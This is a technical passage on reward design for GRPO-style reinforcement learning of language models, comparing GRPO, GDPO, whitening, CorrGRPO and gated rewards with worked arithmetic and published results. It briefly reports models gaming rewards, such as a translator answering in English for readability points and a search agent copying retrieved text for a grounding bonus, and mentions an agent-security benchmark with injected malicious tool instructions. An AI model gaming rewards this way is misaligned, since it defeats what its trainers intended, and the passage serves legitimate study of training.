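Masood and colleagues offer another explanation for why correctness stayed flat. They write that once the dense reward for asking had saturated, the sparse correctness reward "could not move the policy". They describe this as one reward starving another, and suggest lowering the weight of the asking reward or raising the weight of the correctness reward.

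In GRPO, a reward that every rollout in a group earns equally doesn't change the advantages. Suppose the asking reward is saturated, so all four rollouts in a group earn 0.6 for asking, and one of them also earns 1 for passing every test. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6. The mean is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 and 1.73. Without the asking reward, the totals would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages would be the same, so the whole signal comes from correctness. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) prove in *Goldilocks RL* that the same holds for any extra reward that settles at a constant.

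At 96%, saturation is not quite complete. If the rate were the same on every task, about 28% of groups of eight would still contain at least one guess. In a group where one rollout guesses and fails, one asks and passes, and six ask and fail, the successful rollout gets an advantage of 2, the guess gets -2 and the rest get 0. If the rollout that guessed had instead asked and failed, the successful rollout would have had an advantage of 2.65. The guess therefore weakens the push towards correct code by about a quarter, but does not starve it.

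Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a reward near its upper limit can keep substantial influence if it still varies within groups, a condition the Amazon remark omits. Their training curves even suggest the opposite of the remark. They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and length, using a version of GRPO that normalises each component separately, and correctness improved greatly only when the length reward was close to its maximum.

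Starving is more plausible earlier in the run, when the model still asks in some rollouts and guesses in others. Suppose that 2% of rollouts pass all the tests and the rest pass none, that success is unrelated to asking, and that groups are large. The correlation between correctness and the advantage then roughly doubles as asking becomes more common, from 0.28 when 34% of rollouts ask to 0.58 when 96% do.

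The broken scorer is enough to explain what happened in the Amazon run. Neither of the suggested weight changes would have helped until someone repaired it.

With a working scorer, rare success could have had much the same effect. At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no complete success. Mahrooghi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on update strength for a pass-or-fail reward, proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. At 2%, this limit is 28% of its value at 50%. The Amazon reward gives credit for each test passed, which would make the problem less severe. Training on asking could conceivably also have made the model's programs more alike, leaving fewer differences for the tests to detect, but the team published no evidence for or against this.

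This evidence comes from one training run, reported by a company describing its own product. Masood and colleagues don't report the group size, the number of training steps or any repeated runs. They advise readers to remove or revive each component to find out whether it matters, but publish no such experiment. They write that better instrumentation fixed the problem, but give no correctness figures from after the repair. The run is good evidence that a dead component can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show how often this happens or what the four-part reward achieves when all four parts work.

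### When one component varies much more than another

Even a component that varies and carries useful information can have little influence if another varies much more. Ichihara and colleagues give the exact relation for large groups:

$$\text{corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is a weighted component, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The covariance measures how much two components rise and fall together. When the components are uncorrelated, all the covariances are zero and the expression reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

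Hu and colleagues work through a group of four rollouts with three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but their standard deviations are only about 0.42. The third is nearly unrelated to either, has a standard deviation of about 3.76, and accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. The formula then gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.98 for the large reward and 0.31 for each of the small ones. Although the two small rewards independently favour the same rollouts, they have little influence on the advantage because the third has a larger range of values.

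A reward can have a large spread just because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options, each with its own hidden value. Each of three rewards was roughly that value plus random noise whose standard deviation was 10 in one reward, about 1 in another and 0.1 in the last. Over five runs with groups of eight, GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, although the least noisy is by far the best guide to which option to choose. Most of the differences within each group came from the noise in the noisiest reward.

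They saw the same imbalance in translation from English to Japanese. One reward measured accuracy against a reference translation, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability had the larger spread in the training curves they show. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised the average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Difficult Japanese words reduce the readability score, and in one published example the model avoided them by answering in English, which scored 0.99. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model's translations were preferred to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

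GRPO also lowered the accuracy score of the two other starting models, but the judge still preferred their new translations in 66% and 53% of cases. A dominant reward can improve the result if it measures something worth having and the model finds no absurd way to earn it. The usual proposal is to normalise each component before adding them, so that a component no longer has more influence just because its range is larger.

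### Components that pull in opposite directions

The covariance term in the formula can also be negative, when rollouts that do well on one component tend to do badly on another. Suppose two components have weighted standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of -0.5. Their covariance is -1.5, so the numerator for the smaller component is 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, and its correlation with the advantage is -0.19. Rollouts that score well on this component tend to get lower advantages, so on balance training discourages the behaviour it measures, even though its weight in the reward is positive.

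Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with GRPO on a pass-or-fail correctness reward and a length reward that began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The average answer shrank from 2,212 tokens to 834, and average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell from 47.8% to 33.2%. Nearly all the loss came from competition problems. On AIME24, the hardest set, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 8.3%, while on the easier MATH500 it went from 60.0% to 59.6%. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, so correctness and brevity conflict on them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this conflict from that of differences in the two rewards' spread, and both may have contributed.

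Opposed components can also cancel each other out. Under the Amazon reward, a group might contain one rollout that guesses and passes every test, and seven that ask a question and then write useless code. Both components vary within the group, but their differences exactly offset each other, so all eight rollouts score 0.6. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about either asking or correctness.

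Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, measure how much signal survives such a conflict. They compute an advantage $A_k$ for each component separately and then, for each rollout, take

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|}$$

The ratio is 1 when the components agree on the direction of the update and 0 when they cancel completely. With equal weights, advantages of 2 and -1 leave a third of the signal. Liu and colleagues found conflicting rollouts in every setting for which they report training curves. When models were learning to call tools, the conflicts faded early in some runs and lasted or peaked later in others. Adding a third reward made conflicts more common at the start. When models were trained to be both useful and harmless, conflicts continued throughout training.

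Many rollouts with conflicting advantages are correct. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, examined tool-calling rollouts that a filter had removed because their advantages had opposite signs. Between 23% and 27% had exactly the right sequence of tool calls. One of the rewards increased with the length of the reasoning, up to 512 words, so a correct call after brief reasoning could easily receive advantages of opposite signs.

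The label also depends on the other rollouts in the group, because a rollout can be longer than average in one group and shorter than average in another. When Xu and colleagues kept a rollout fixed and enlarged its group from 4 to 64, the label changed in 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three. Much of the apparent conflict in groups of four is therefore due to chance.

The same arithmetic can give a correct rollout a negative advantage. Suppose that three rollouts ask and one guesses, and that the guess and one of the three that ask pass every test. The rollout that asks and passes gets a reward of 1.6, and the other three get 0.6 each. The correct guess therefore has an advantage of -0.58, the same as the two rollouts that ask but produce useless programs. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen whenever a composite reward adds other components to correctness.

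Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer intended. A designer who values a good question as much as a working program should accept the tie between a perfect guess and a question followed by useless code. The Amazon task was meant partly to discourage lucky guesses. But the negative advantage also applies to the correct program, so it discourages the good code along with the failure to ask.

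### A healthy total over a failing part

Dead components, unequal spread and cancellation all affect the update, and any of them can be accompanied by masking, which makes the problem harder for the person running the training to notice. If correctness had been the only component in the Amazon run, the broken scorer would have produced a flat reward curve and zero advantages from the start, and somebody would probably have investigated. Instead, the asking reward kept the total reward changing, which hid the fault. Logging each component's within-group spread would have exposed it.

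A component can fail in this way even when its scorer works. *TIER* (2026) trained models to combine several tools and compared different sets of reward components, keeping the model, the training algorithm and the number of rollouts fixed. The basic reward covered format and answer correctness. Overall accuracy fell when a reward was added for tool calls that ran without an error but none was added for calls with the right structure. The model had learned to send most questions to a few tools that reliably ran, which earned it the execution reward even as it gave wrong answers. In such a run, the total reward can rise while the answers get worse.

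More components make the total reward harder to interpret. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) earns reward for correctness and for basing its answer on retrieved passages, and loses it for tool use, repeated searches and malformed calls. Its total can therefore rise because its answers improved or because it searched less.

An outcome reward can also hide the failure of a behaviour that has no reward of its own. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that were trained on the outcome alone and had to ask for information before answering, including in a medical setting. The reward went up, but the agents' choice of questions stopped improving or got worse. The experimenters then kept the sequence of questions fixed and had either the agent or a stronger method, such as hand-written rules or a more capable model,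 interpret the answers. Good questions were much more strongly related to the reward when the stronger method interpreted the answers. The agent often failed to use what it had learned, so a good question earned little more reward than a bad one.

This kind of masking would persist even with perfect monitoring, because the reward is accurate and the questions really aren't helping. It could also have limited the Amazon run after the repair. If Nova Lite asked the right question but ignored the answer when it wrote the program, working tests would still have shown little benefit from asking. Giving the model the full specification at the start would test for this. If its programs still failed, better questions alone could not have fixed them.

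## Does normalising each component separately restore the balance?

When one component has little influence because another varies more, the obvious remedy is to put both on the same scale before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues (2025) proposed MO-GRPO, which does this by reweighting each reward according to its variance. The best-known version is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), introduced by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026). GDPO corrects for differences in scale, and in most published comparisons it raises the training reward. It improves accuracy on new problems less reliably, and the same calculation can turn a trivial mistake into the strongest signal in a group.

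### What the total hides

The NVIDIA team begins with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of -0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the standard deviation with $n-1$. The convention in the airline table would give -1 and 1.) A rollout that meets both criteria when the other meets neither therefore gets the same advantage as one that leads on a single criterion. GDPO gives -1.4142 and 1.4142 for totals of 0 and 2, and keeps -0.7071 and 0.7071 for the other two pairs.

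The loss in this example comes from the division, not the summing. Without the division, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of -0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give -1 and 1. Summing instead loses the information about which components the points came from. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, in groups of three or more with the other rollouts fixed, a rollout's GRPO advantage depends only on its total, so every way of reaching that total gets the same advantage.

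Their work at Apple concerns image captions. Suppose one caption scores 0.20 and 0.85 on two rewards, and another scores 0.82 and 0.18. A third caption could reach a total of 1.4 by scoring 0.7 on both rewards, or by scoring 1.0 and 0.4. GRPO would give it an advantage of 1.40 in either case. Normalising the rewards separately and adding the results gives an advantage of 0.90 for the balanced caption and 0.68 for the lopsided one.

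Whether this is an improvement depends on what the weights mean. If a point on one reward is worth a point on the other, the two captions should tie. GDPO also ends with a single number per rollout, so it can also produce ties. In the airline group, the lucky guess in B and the botched job in C both get zero under GDPO, as they do under GRPO. Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and treat GDPO's larger count as a more expressive signal, but adding random noise to the rewards would also raise that count.

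### The calculation

GDPO has three steps. It first normalises each component $k$ within the group:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then weights and adds the results for each rollout:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Finally it normalises these sums over the whole batch, meaning the rollouts for all the prompts in one training step:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

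The sums in each group already average zero, so the last step amounts to dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number. This division keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds reward components. In the NVIDIA team's tests, runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

GRPO divides every component's deviation by the standard deviation of the total reward, whereas GDPO divides it by that component's own standard deviation. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show that a component's effective weight on each prompt under GDPO is $w_k$ divided by the component's within-group standard deviation. GDPO therefore changes the weights automatically from prompt to prompt.

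The effect is large when components have different ranges. In the NVIDIA tool-calling experiment, correctness runs from -3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. Here is a group of four at the extremes of both, with equal weights and GDPO's sums before the batch step:

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, right format | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
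| Wrong call, right format | -3 | 1 | -0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, wrong format | -3 | 0 | -1.15 | -2 |

Under GRPO, correctness determines the sign of every advantage and format only adjusts the size. GDPO gives them equal influence, so a right call in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong call in the right format. This is an improvement if the designer gave correctness a wider range by accident, but a designer who did so because correctness matters more has to restore that preference through the weights.

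### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 tool-calling examples. Each run lasted 100 steps with four rollouts per question. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose average weights the three accuracy columns below equally. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs of each method.

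| Model and training | Live | Non-live | Multi-turn | Average | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 37.89 | 15.63 | 0.12 | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 50.63 | 37.87 | 2.04 | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 55.36 | 40.58 | 2.50 | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3B, untrained | 63.57 | 30.75 | 1.38 | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| 3B, GRPO | 69.23 | 45.24 | 3.14 | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| 3B, GDPO | 71.22 | 46.79 | 4.59 | 40.87 | 82.23 |

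GDPO does better in every column, and the five runs make this stronger evidence than most comparisons in the field. But on multi-turn tasks the smaller model improves only from 2.04% to 2.50%, and both models still fail more than 95% of those tasks. The training examples pair a question with the correct tool calls, so each rollout is a single response, which makes the experiment good evidence about single tool calls but very weak evidence about long exchanges.

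The mathematics experiment used two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The team trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO's average accuracy was higher than GRPO's by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Much of the gain came from AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The smallest model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO therefore kept almost all of the model's accuracy while the share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps in that run, so stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap.

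GDPO had a clearer advantage on length. It produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test set.

For code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on the share of tests passed and a length reward, which they gave only when a program passed every test. GDPO raised the average pass rate over four test sets from 60.9% to 63.4%. When they added a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rate (61.9% and 62.0%), but GDPO had fewer overlong answers (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%).

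The gap was far bigger in Apple's captioning experiment. Ye and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with equally weighted rewards for precision, coverage of a reference caption and quality of language. On DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, the model's score rose from 43.3 to 52.0 with separate normalisation but fell to 38.0 when they summed the rewards first. On CapArena, which compares captions head to head, it rose from -34.0 to -12.0 with separate normalisation and fell to -71.8 with summing first. Summing first also shortened the captions from 131 words or tokens to 96, while separate normalisation lengthened them to 203. The model trained on summed rewards may have learned to avoid mistakes by describing less, a failure the team also saw when they removed the length limits. For their main results they gave precision a third of the weight of the other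 two rewards, so they still had to choose weights when normalising separately.

### Keeping the sum but dropping the division

Dividing by the total's standard deviation can erase the difference between a one-point lead and a two-point lead. A simpler remedy than normalising each component separately is to subtract the group mean without dividing. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, already does this to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. Liu and colleagues tried it on the 1.5B tool-calling model, again with five runs. The correctness reward rose about as high in training as with GDPO, but average test accuracy was 29.26%, slightly below GRPO's, and 0% of answers were in the correct format.

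They attribute the failure to instability, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific cause. Without the division, a group split evenly between the best and worst correctness scores has deviations of 3, while a group that differs only in format has deviations of at most 0.75. Format-only groups then contribute little to the batch, whereas GRPO gives both kinds of group a full-strength update. This explains slow learning but not a fall from 4.74% before training to zero, so something else was probably discouraging the format.

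*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reached the opposite conclusion about the same change. In its experiments on long tasks where agents rarely succeed, dividing by the standard deviation was enough on its own to turn harmless training catastrophic. In both cases, the division scales a small difference up to a full-strength update. This helped when the minor component rewarded a format the model needed, but ruined the agent when it rewarded accurate predictions, as described earlier.

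Two other papers describe the same amplification. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate, and this bound grows as the reward variance within a group shrinks. In *TRiMS* (2026), which shortens a model's reasoning, the problem arose when strict length limits made successes rare, because a lone success in a group got an excessive advantage. To fix this, *TRiMS* still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch.

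### A lone success and a lone slip

GDPO applies the division to every component, so it can amplify several small differences at once. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, it has a normalised outcome score of 3.87 and each failure has -0.26. If 15 rollouts have perfect formatting and one has a misplaced tag, that one has a normalised format score of -3.87. (With $n-1$ in the standard deviation, both figures become 3.75 in size.) The success and the misplaced tag therefore get scores of equal size, although only the success matters.

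Normalising each component separately makes a rare success stand out, which is what a trainer wants. Suppose the only success in a group didn't ask a question, but eight of the failures did. With equal weights, GRPO gives the success and those eight failures the same total reward and so the same advantage, 0.88. GDPO gives the success 2.87 and each of the eight failures 0.74, before the batch step.

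If half the rollouts in a group of 16 are correct and one of the correct ones contains the formatting slip, GRPO gives that rollout the same advantage as a wrong answer in perfect format, -0.88. GDPO gives it -2.87 and the well-formatted wrong answers -0.74, so training with GDPO discourages the correct answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one. The same effect probably contributed to GDPO's better control of length in mathematics, where nearly every answer soon met the limit and the rare violations were therefore penalised heavily.

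How often this happens depends on the group size and the type of reward. Olaleye and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail reward that varies within a group of four always has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so GDPO hardly changes the balance between two such rewards. Continuous scores are more susceptible. In their tool-calling set-up, an acceptable answer could only get a length score between 0.61 and about 0.76. When four acceptable answers differed slightly in length, GDPO stretched the differences in their length scores to the same spread as any other component.

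Equal influence can also be the wrong goal when one component should dominate. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents over several turns, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised components.

### Comparisons by other teams

Olaleye and colleagues ran GRPO and GDPO in the same code, on the 1.5B model that NVIDIA used, with two components (accuracy and format), three (adding length) and four (adding the structure of the call). The training reward below is the weighted reward averaged over all 500 steps, so values in different rows are not comparable. Held-out accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 on 500 new prompts.

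| Components | Runs | Training reward, GRPO / GDPO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.986 / 0.985 | 0.479 / 0.474 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.013 / 1.089 | 0.397 / 0.446 |
| 4 | 3 (2 for accuracy) | 1.116 / 1.257 | 0.519 / 0.516 |

GDPO's training reward was clearly higher than GRPO's with three and four components. Its held-out accuracy was higher only with three, and that gap of 0.049 was smaller than the standard deviation of GRPO's runs, 0.076. With two and four components, GRPO's accuracy was equal or slightly higher. A higher training reward therefore didn't lead to more accurate calls on new prompts, partly because that reward includes the secondary components and is higher for a model that learns them early.

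Hu and colleagues found much the same in code generation. Averaged over four test sets, GDPO's pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, and 1.6 points higher for the 7B model. Both teams were comparing GDPO with a method of their own, so they had no incentive to tune it. Still, the contrast with NVIDIA's results suggests that GDPO's benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

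### Four failed runs on a search agent

The most negative report comes from a long task with many tool calls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes four attempts to train a search agent with separately normalised components. The book is also the source of the five-part search reward described earlier, in which F1 measures correctness. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, although both normalise each component within the group and then combine them.

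None of the four runs beat the earlier agent, which learned from a single combined reward. The first run used the five original reward components and failed. The second replaced them with components for search strategy and crashed. The third made those components depend on correctness, but it learned nothing and ran out of memory near step 213. The fourth rewarded the marginal value of each action within a budget and had learned nothing by about step 250.

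Verma attributes the problem to correlation between the components. An agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers well and to spend more, so, in Verma's account, normalising these scores separately produces updates that contradict each other. This is only partly convincing, because updates cancel only when components pull in opposite directions. Cost does pull against F1, since better searching earns more F1 but a larger cost penalty. F1 and grounding rise together, so their updates reinforce each other.

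The other half of the diagnosis, that normalising diluted the F1 signal, is more plausible. With five uncorrelated components, each normalised and equally weighted, F1's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, regardless of its share of the original reward. The earlier agent's reward kept correctness dominant by making the behavioural components depend on it.

The four runs don't firmly support Verma's conclusion that the result is a clean negative. One run ended early in a crash and another in a memory failure, the best scores of the first two runs weren't measured, and each variant was run only once. Three of the four runs also changed the reward components. The successful agent used a rule that limits updates on the tokens most responsible for a loss of variety in the model's output, and its evaluations continued to step 750. Verma's chapter on the four runs doesn't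 describe normalising over the batch, and without that step NVIDIA's runs sometimes failed to converge. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent with NVIDIA's version, so the task alone does not seem to rule out the approach.

### Components that measure the same thing

Normalising each component separately doesn't remove the correlation between components, and it can make double counting worse. In the Amazon reward, the bonus for asking and the deduction for guessing mostly score the same choice, and together they counted as much as correctness. Normalising all three and weighting them equally would make that choice count twice as much as correctness.

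Whitening addresses this by removing the correlation between the normalised scores before the weights are applied. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) found considerable correlation between rewards under GDPO, especially in code, writing and mathematics, and used whitening to reduce it.

Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that whitens the rewards and found that it can reverse the sign of a reward's weight. With three components, its training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, but its held-out accuracy was slightly lower, 0.438 against 0.446. In a mathematics test, they gave a weight of 1.0 to a correct answer and 0.3 to a correct answer in the right format. The two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, so whitening turned the weights into 2.94 and -2.01. The model then earned a higher advantage for leaving the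 format out, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. For two rewards with weights $a > b$, whitening flips the sign of the smaller weight when the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 here, so it is safer to merge near-duplicate rewards by hand.

### CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues propose a different change in *CorrGRPO*. GRPO's denominator, the standard deviation of the total, is the square root of the sum of all the covariances between components. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two components' standard deviations, so the component with the largest spread dominates the denominator. CorrGRPO uses the correlations alone:

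$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \left(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_k$ already includes its weight, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between components $l$ and $m$ within the group. Each component that varies within the group adds 1 for its correlation with itself, and a component that doesn't vary adds nothing.

In the group from the previous section whose standard deviations were about 0.42, 0.42 and 3.76, GRPO's denominator is 3.94 and CorrGRPO's is 2.32, so CorrGRPO makes every advantage 1.70 times as large. The numerator is the same, so the large component's correlation with the advantage is still 0.98 and the small ones' is still 0.31. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, CorrGRPO keeps the direction of each group's update and changes only its size. It therefore cannot restore the influence of a component that another outweighs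 within the same group.

CorrGRPO can change how much one group counts relative to another. If only one component varies, the denominator is 1 and the advantage is the weighted deviation. Suppose eight programs all fail, and the only difference is that one loses 0.05 for bad formatting. GRPO gives that program an advantage of -2.65, while CorrGRPO gives it -0.04. Groups with only trivial differences therefore contribute almost nothing to the update, much as they do when a trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all.

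The formula works poorly when components oppose each other. If two components have a correlation of -1 but different spreads, the correlations add to zero while the totals still differ, and only the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This should rarely happen with rewards that mostly improve together, like the successive checks on a program.

The coding results compare all three methods by average pass rate over four test sets, in per cent:

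| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

The largest single gain was for the 7B model on the 228 held-out problems from the training source. It solved 55 of them (24.12%) when trained with CorrGRPO and 36 (15.79%) when trained with GRPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without an error under CorrGRPO (80.70%) than under GRPO (85.53%). This pattern is consistent with a method in which the easier, lower-weight checks account for less of the update.

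CorrGRPO got more tool calls completely right than GRPO did for all three models, but the lead was only one to three examples on the 80-example test set drawn from the same source as the training data. On API-Bank, a separate test, the lead was 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The security experiment is the closest to the multi-turn setting. An agent uses several tool calls to complete a user's task, while the tool outputs contain malicious instructions meant to redirect it. It earns one point for finishing the task and one for resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, the training environment, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.13% with GRPO to 89.62% with separate normalisation for a 3B model and from 84.49% to 86.03% for a 7B model, but fell from 80.26% to 79.62% for an 8B model. On Agent Security Bench, which the models hadn't trained on, the score rose for all three, by 1.3 to 16.5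 points.

Both rewards are pass-or-fail and equally weighted, so these gains can't come from a better balance of scales. They must come from giving some groups more weight than others, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the main results give only one figure per model and method. The main comparisons also leave out GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Including it would show how much of the benefit comes from the correlations and how much from no longer magnifying small differences.

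### Matching the remedy to the imbalance

GDPO suits components whose ranges differ for no good reason, such as a correctness score from -3 to 3 and a format score from 0 to 1. It also helps when the reward for a common behaviour would otherwise obscure the reward for a rare success. The trainer should then choose new weights for the normalised scores. If a score can vary only by trivial amounts, a pass mark or a fixed scale for the whole batch is safer than dividing the score by its spread within each group.

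GDPO is unsuitable for groups in which every rollout fails and only a minor component varies, because it gives that component a full normalised score. CorrGRPO, or a batch-wide standard deviation, reduces the influence of such groups. However, the model may then be too slow to learn a minor component that it needs, as the 0% format result suggests.

A component on which all rollouts score the same still contributes nothing under any of these methods, because a deviation of zero remains zero after any rescaling. Components that exactly oppose each other also still cancel. In the earlier Amazon example, one rollout guesses and passes every test while seven ask and then write useless code. GDPO gives the guess 2.65 for correctness and -2.65 for failing to ask, so its total is still zero, as are the totals for the other seven. The designer has to decide in the reward itself whether a correct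 guess is better than a good question followed by a failure, because rescaling cannot settle that.

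## Should good behaviour be rewarded when the result is wrong?

A designer who prefers a correct guess to a good question followed by a failure can gate the behavioural reward, so that it counts only when the outcome reaches a set level. An independent reward, as in the airline and Amazon designs, counts whatever the result. It lets a model learn a useful habit before it succeeds at the task, but it also lets the model collect points for the habit instead of succeeding, which a gate prevents. Gating has done better in experiments so far where the model already succeeds fairly often. Where the model almost never succeeds, a gated reward has little effect until something raises the success rate.

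For the airline group, the gated version below counts the point for asking only if the right booking ends up on the right day.

| Rollout | Independent total | Advantage | Gated total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, succeeds | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.51 |
| B: guesses, succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C: asks, fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | -0.90 |
| D: guesses, fails | 0 | -1.41 | 0 | -0.90 |

The gate breaks the tie between B and C in favour of B, which made the correct booking, but it also gives C's sensible question the same negative advantage as D's wrong guess.

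Adding behavioural rewards regardless of outcome can let a failed rollout score higher than a successful one in the same group. Capping the total behavioural reward below the outcome reward prevents this. But a cap doesn't help when every rollout in the group fails, because even a tiny difference in behavioural reward then determines the whole update. Giving behavioural rewards only to successful rollouts, known as gating, prevents both problems.

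### A search agent that gained reward and lost accuracy

Verma tried both designs on a four-billion-parameter search agent. The original reward was the five-part sum described earlier: F1 weighted at 1, a grounding bonus for how much of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages, and three penalties.

At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Near step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse by step 1,416.

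Verma describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but in the same chapter the agent makes about one query per question at step 1,000. That figure better fits a different kind of reward hacking, in which the agent searches once and copies its answer from the results. Doing so earns the grounding bonus and avoids most of the penalties, even when the question needs two or three searches.

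The drop in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the two averages come from six datasets of that size, the 6.9-point drop has a standard error of about four points.

The replacement reward multiplies the behavioural terms by a function of F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\left(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_m\,m\right)$$

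Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $g$ is grounding, and $c$, $d$ and $m$ are the charges for searches, duplicate queries and malformed calls. The multiplier takes these values:

| F1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

The sigmoid rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is roughly proportional to F1 and does not act as an on/off switch.

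Verma then changed or removed parts of the design:

| Change | Progress | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive searching |
| No gate | Finished | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the structural changes |
| Gate kept, limit on token updates removed | Finished | Unsteady, and worse on questions needing several searches |
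| No grounding bonus | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding seems to matter |
| No search charge | Paused near step 250 | None |
| No charge for duplicates | Not started | None |

The limit on token updates is the rule, mentioned earlier, that keeps the model's outputs from losing variety.

These results only partly support the case for gating. The ungated run didn't collapse, which suggests that the additive reward alone didn't cause the original collapse. The missing limit on token updates may have contributed. The run with the constant gate is harder to interpret. If its multiplier no longer depends on F1, the reward is additive again, with smaller behavioural weights. The difference between that run and the ungated one would then come from the weights or from chance.

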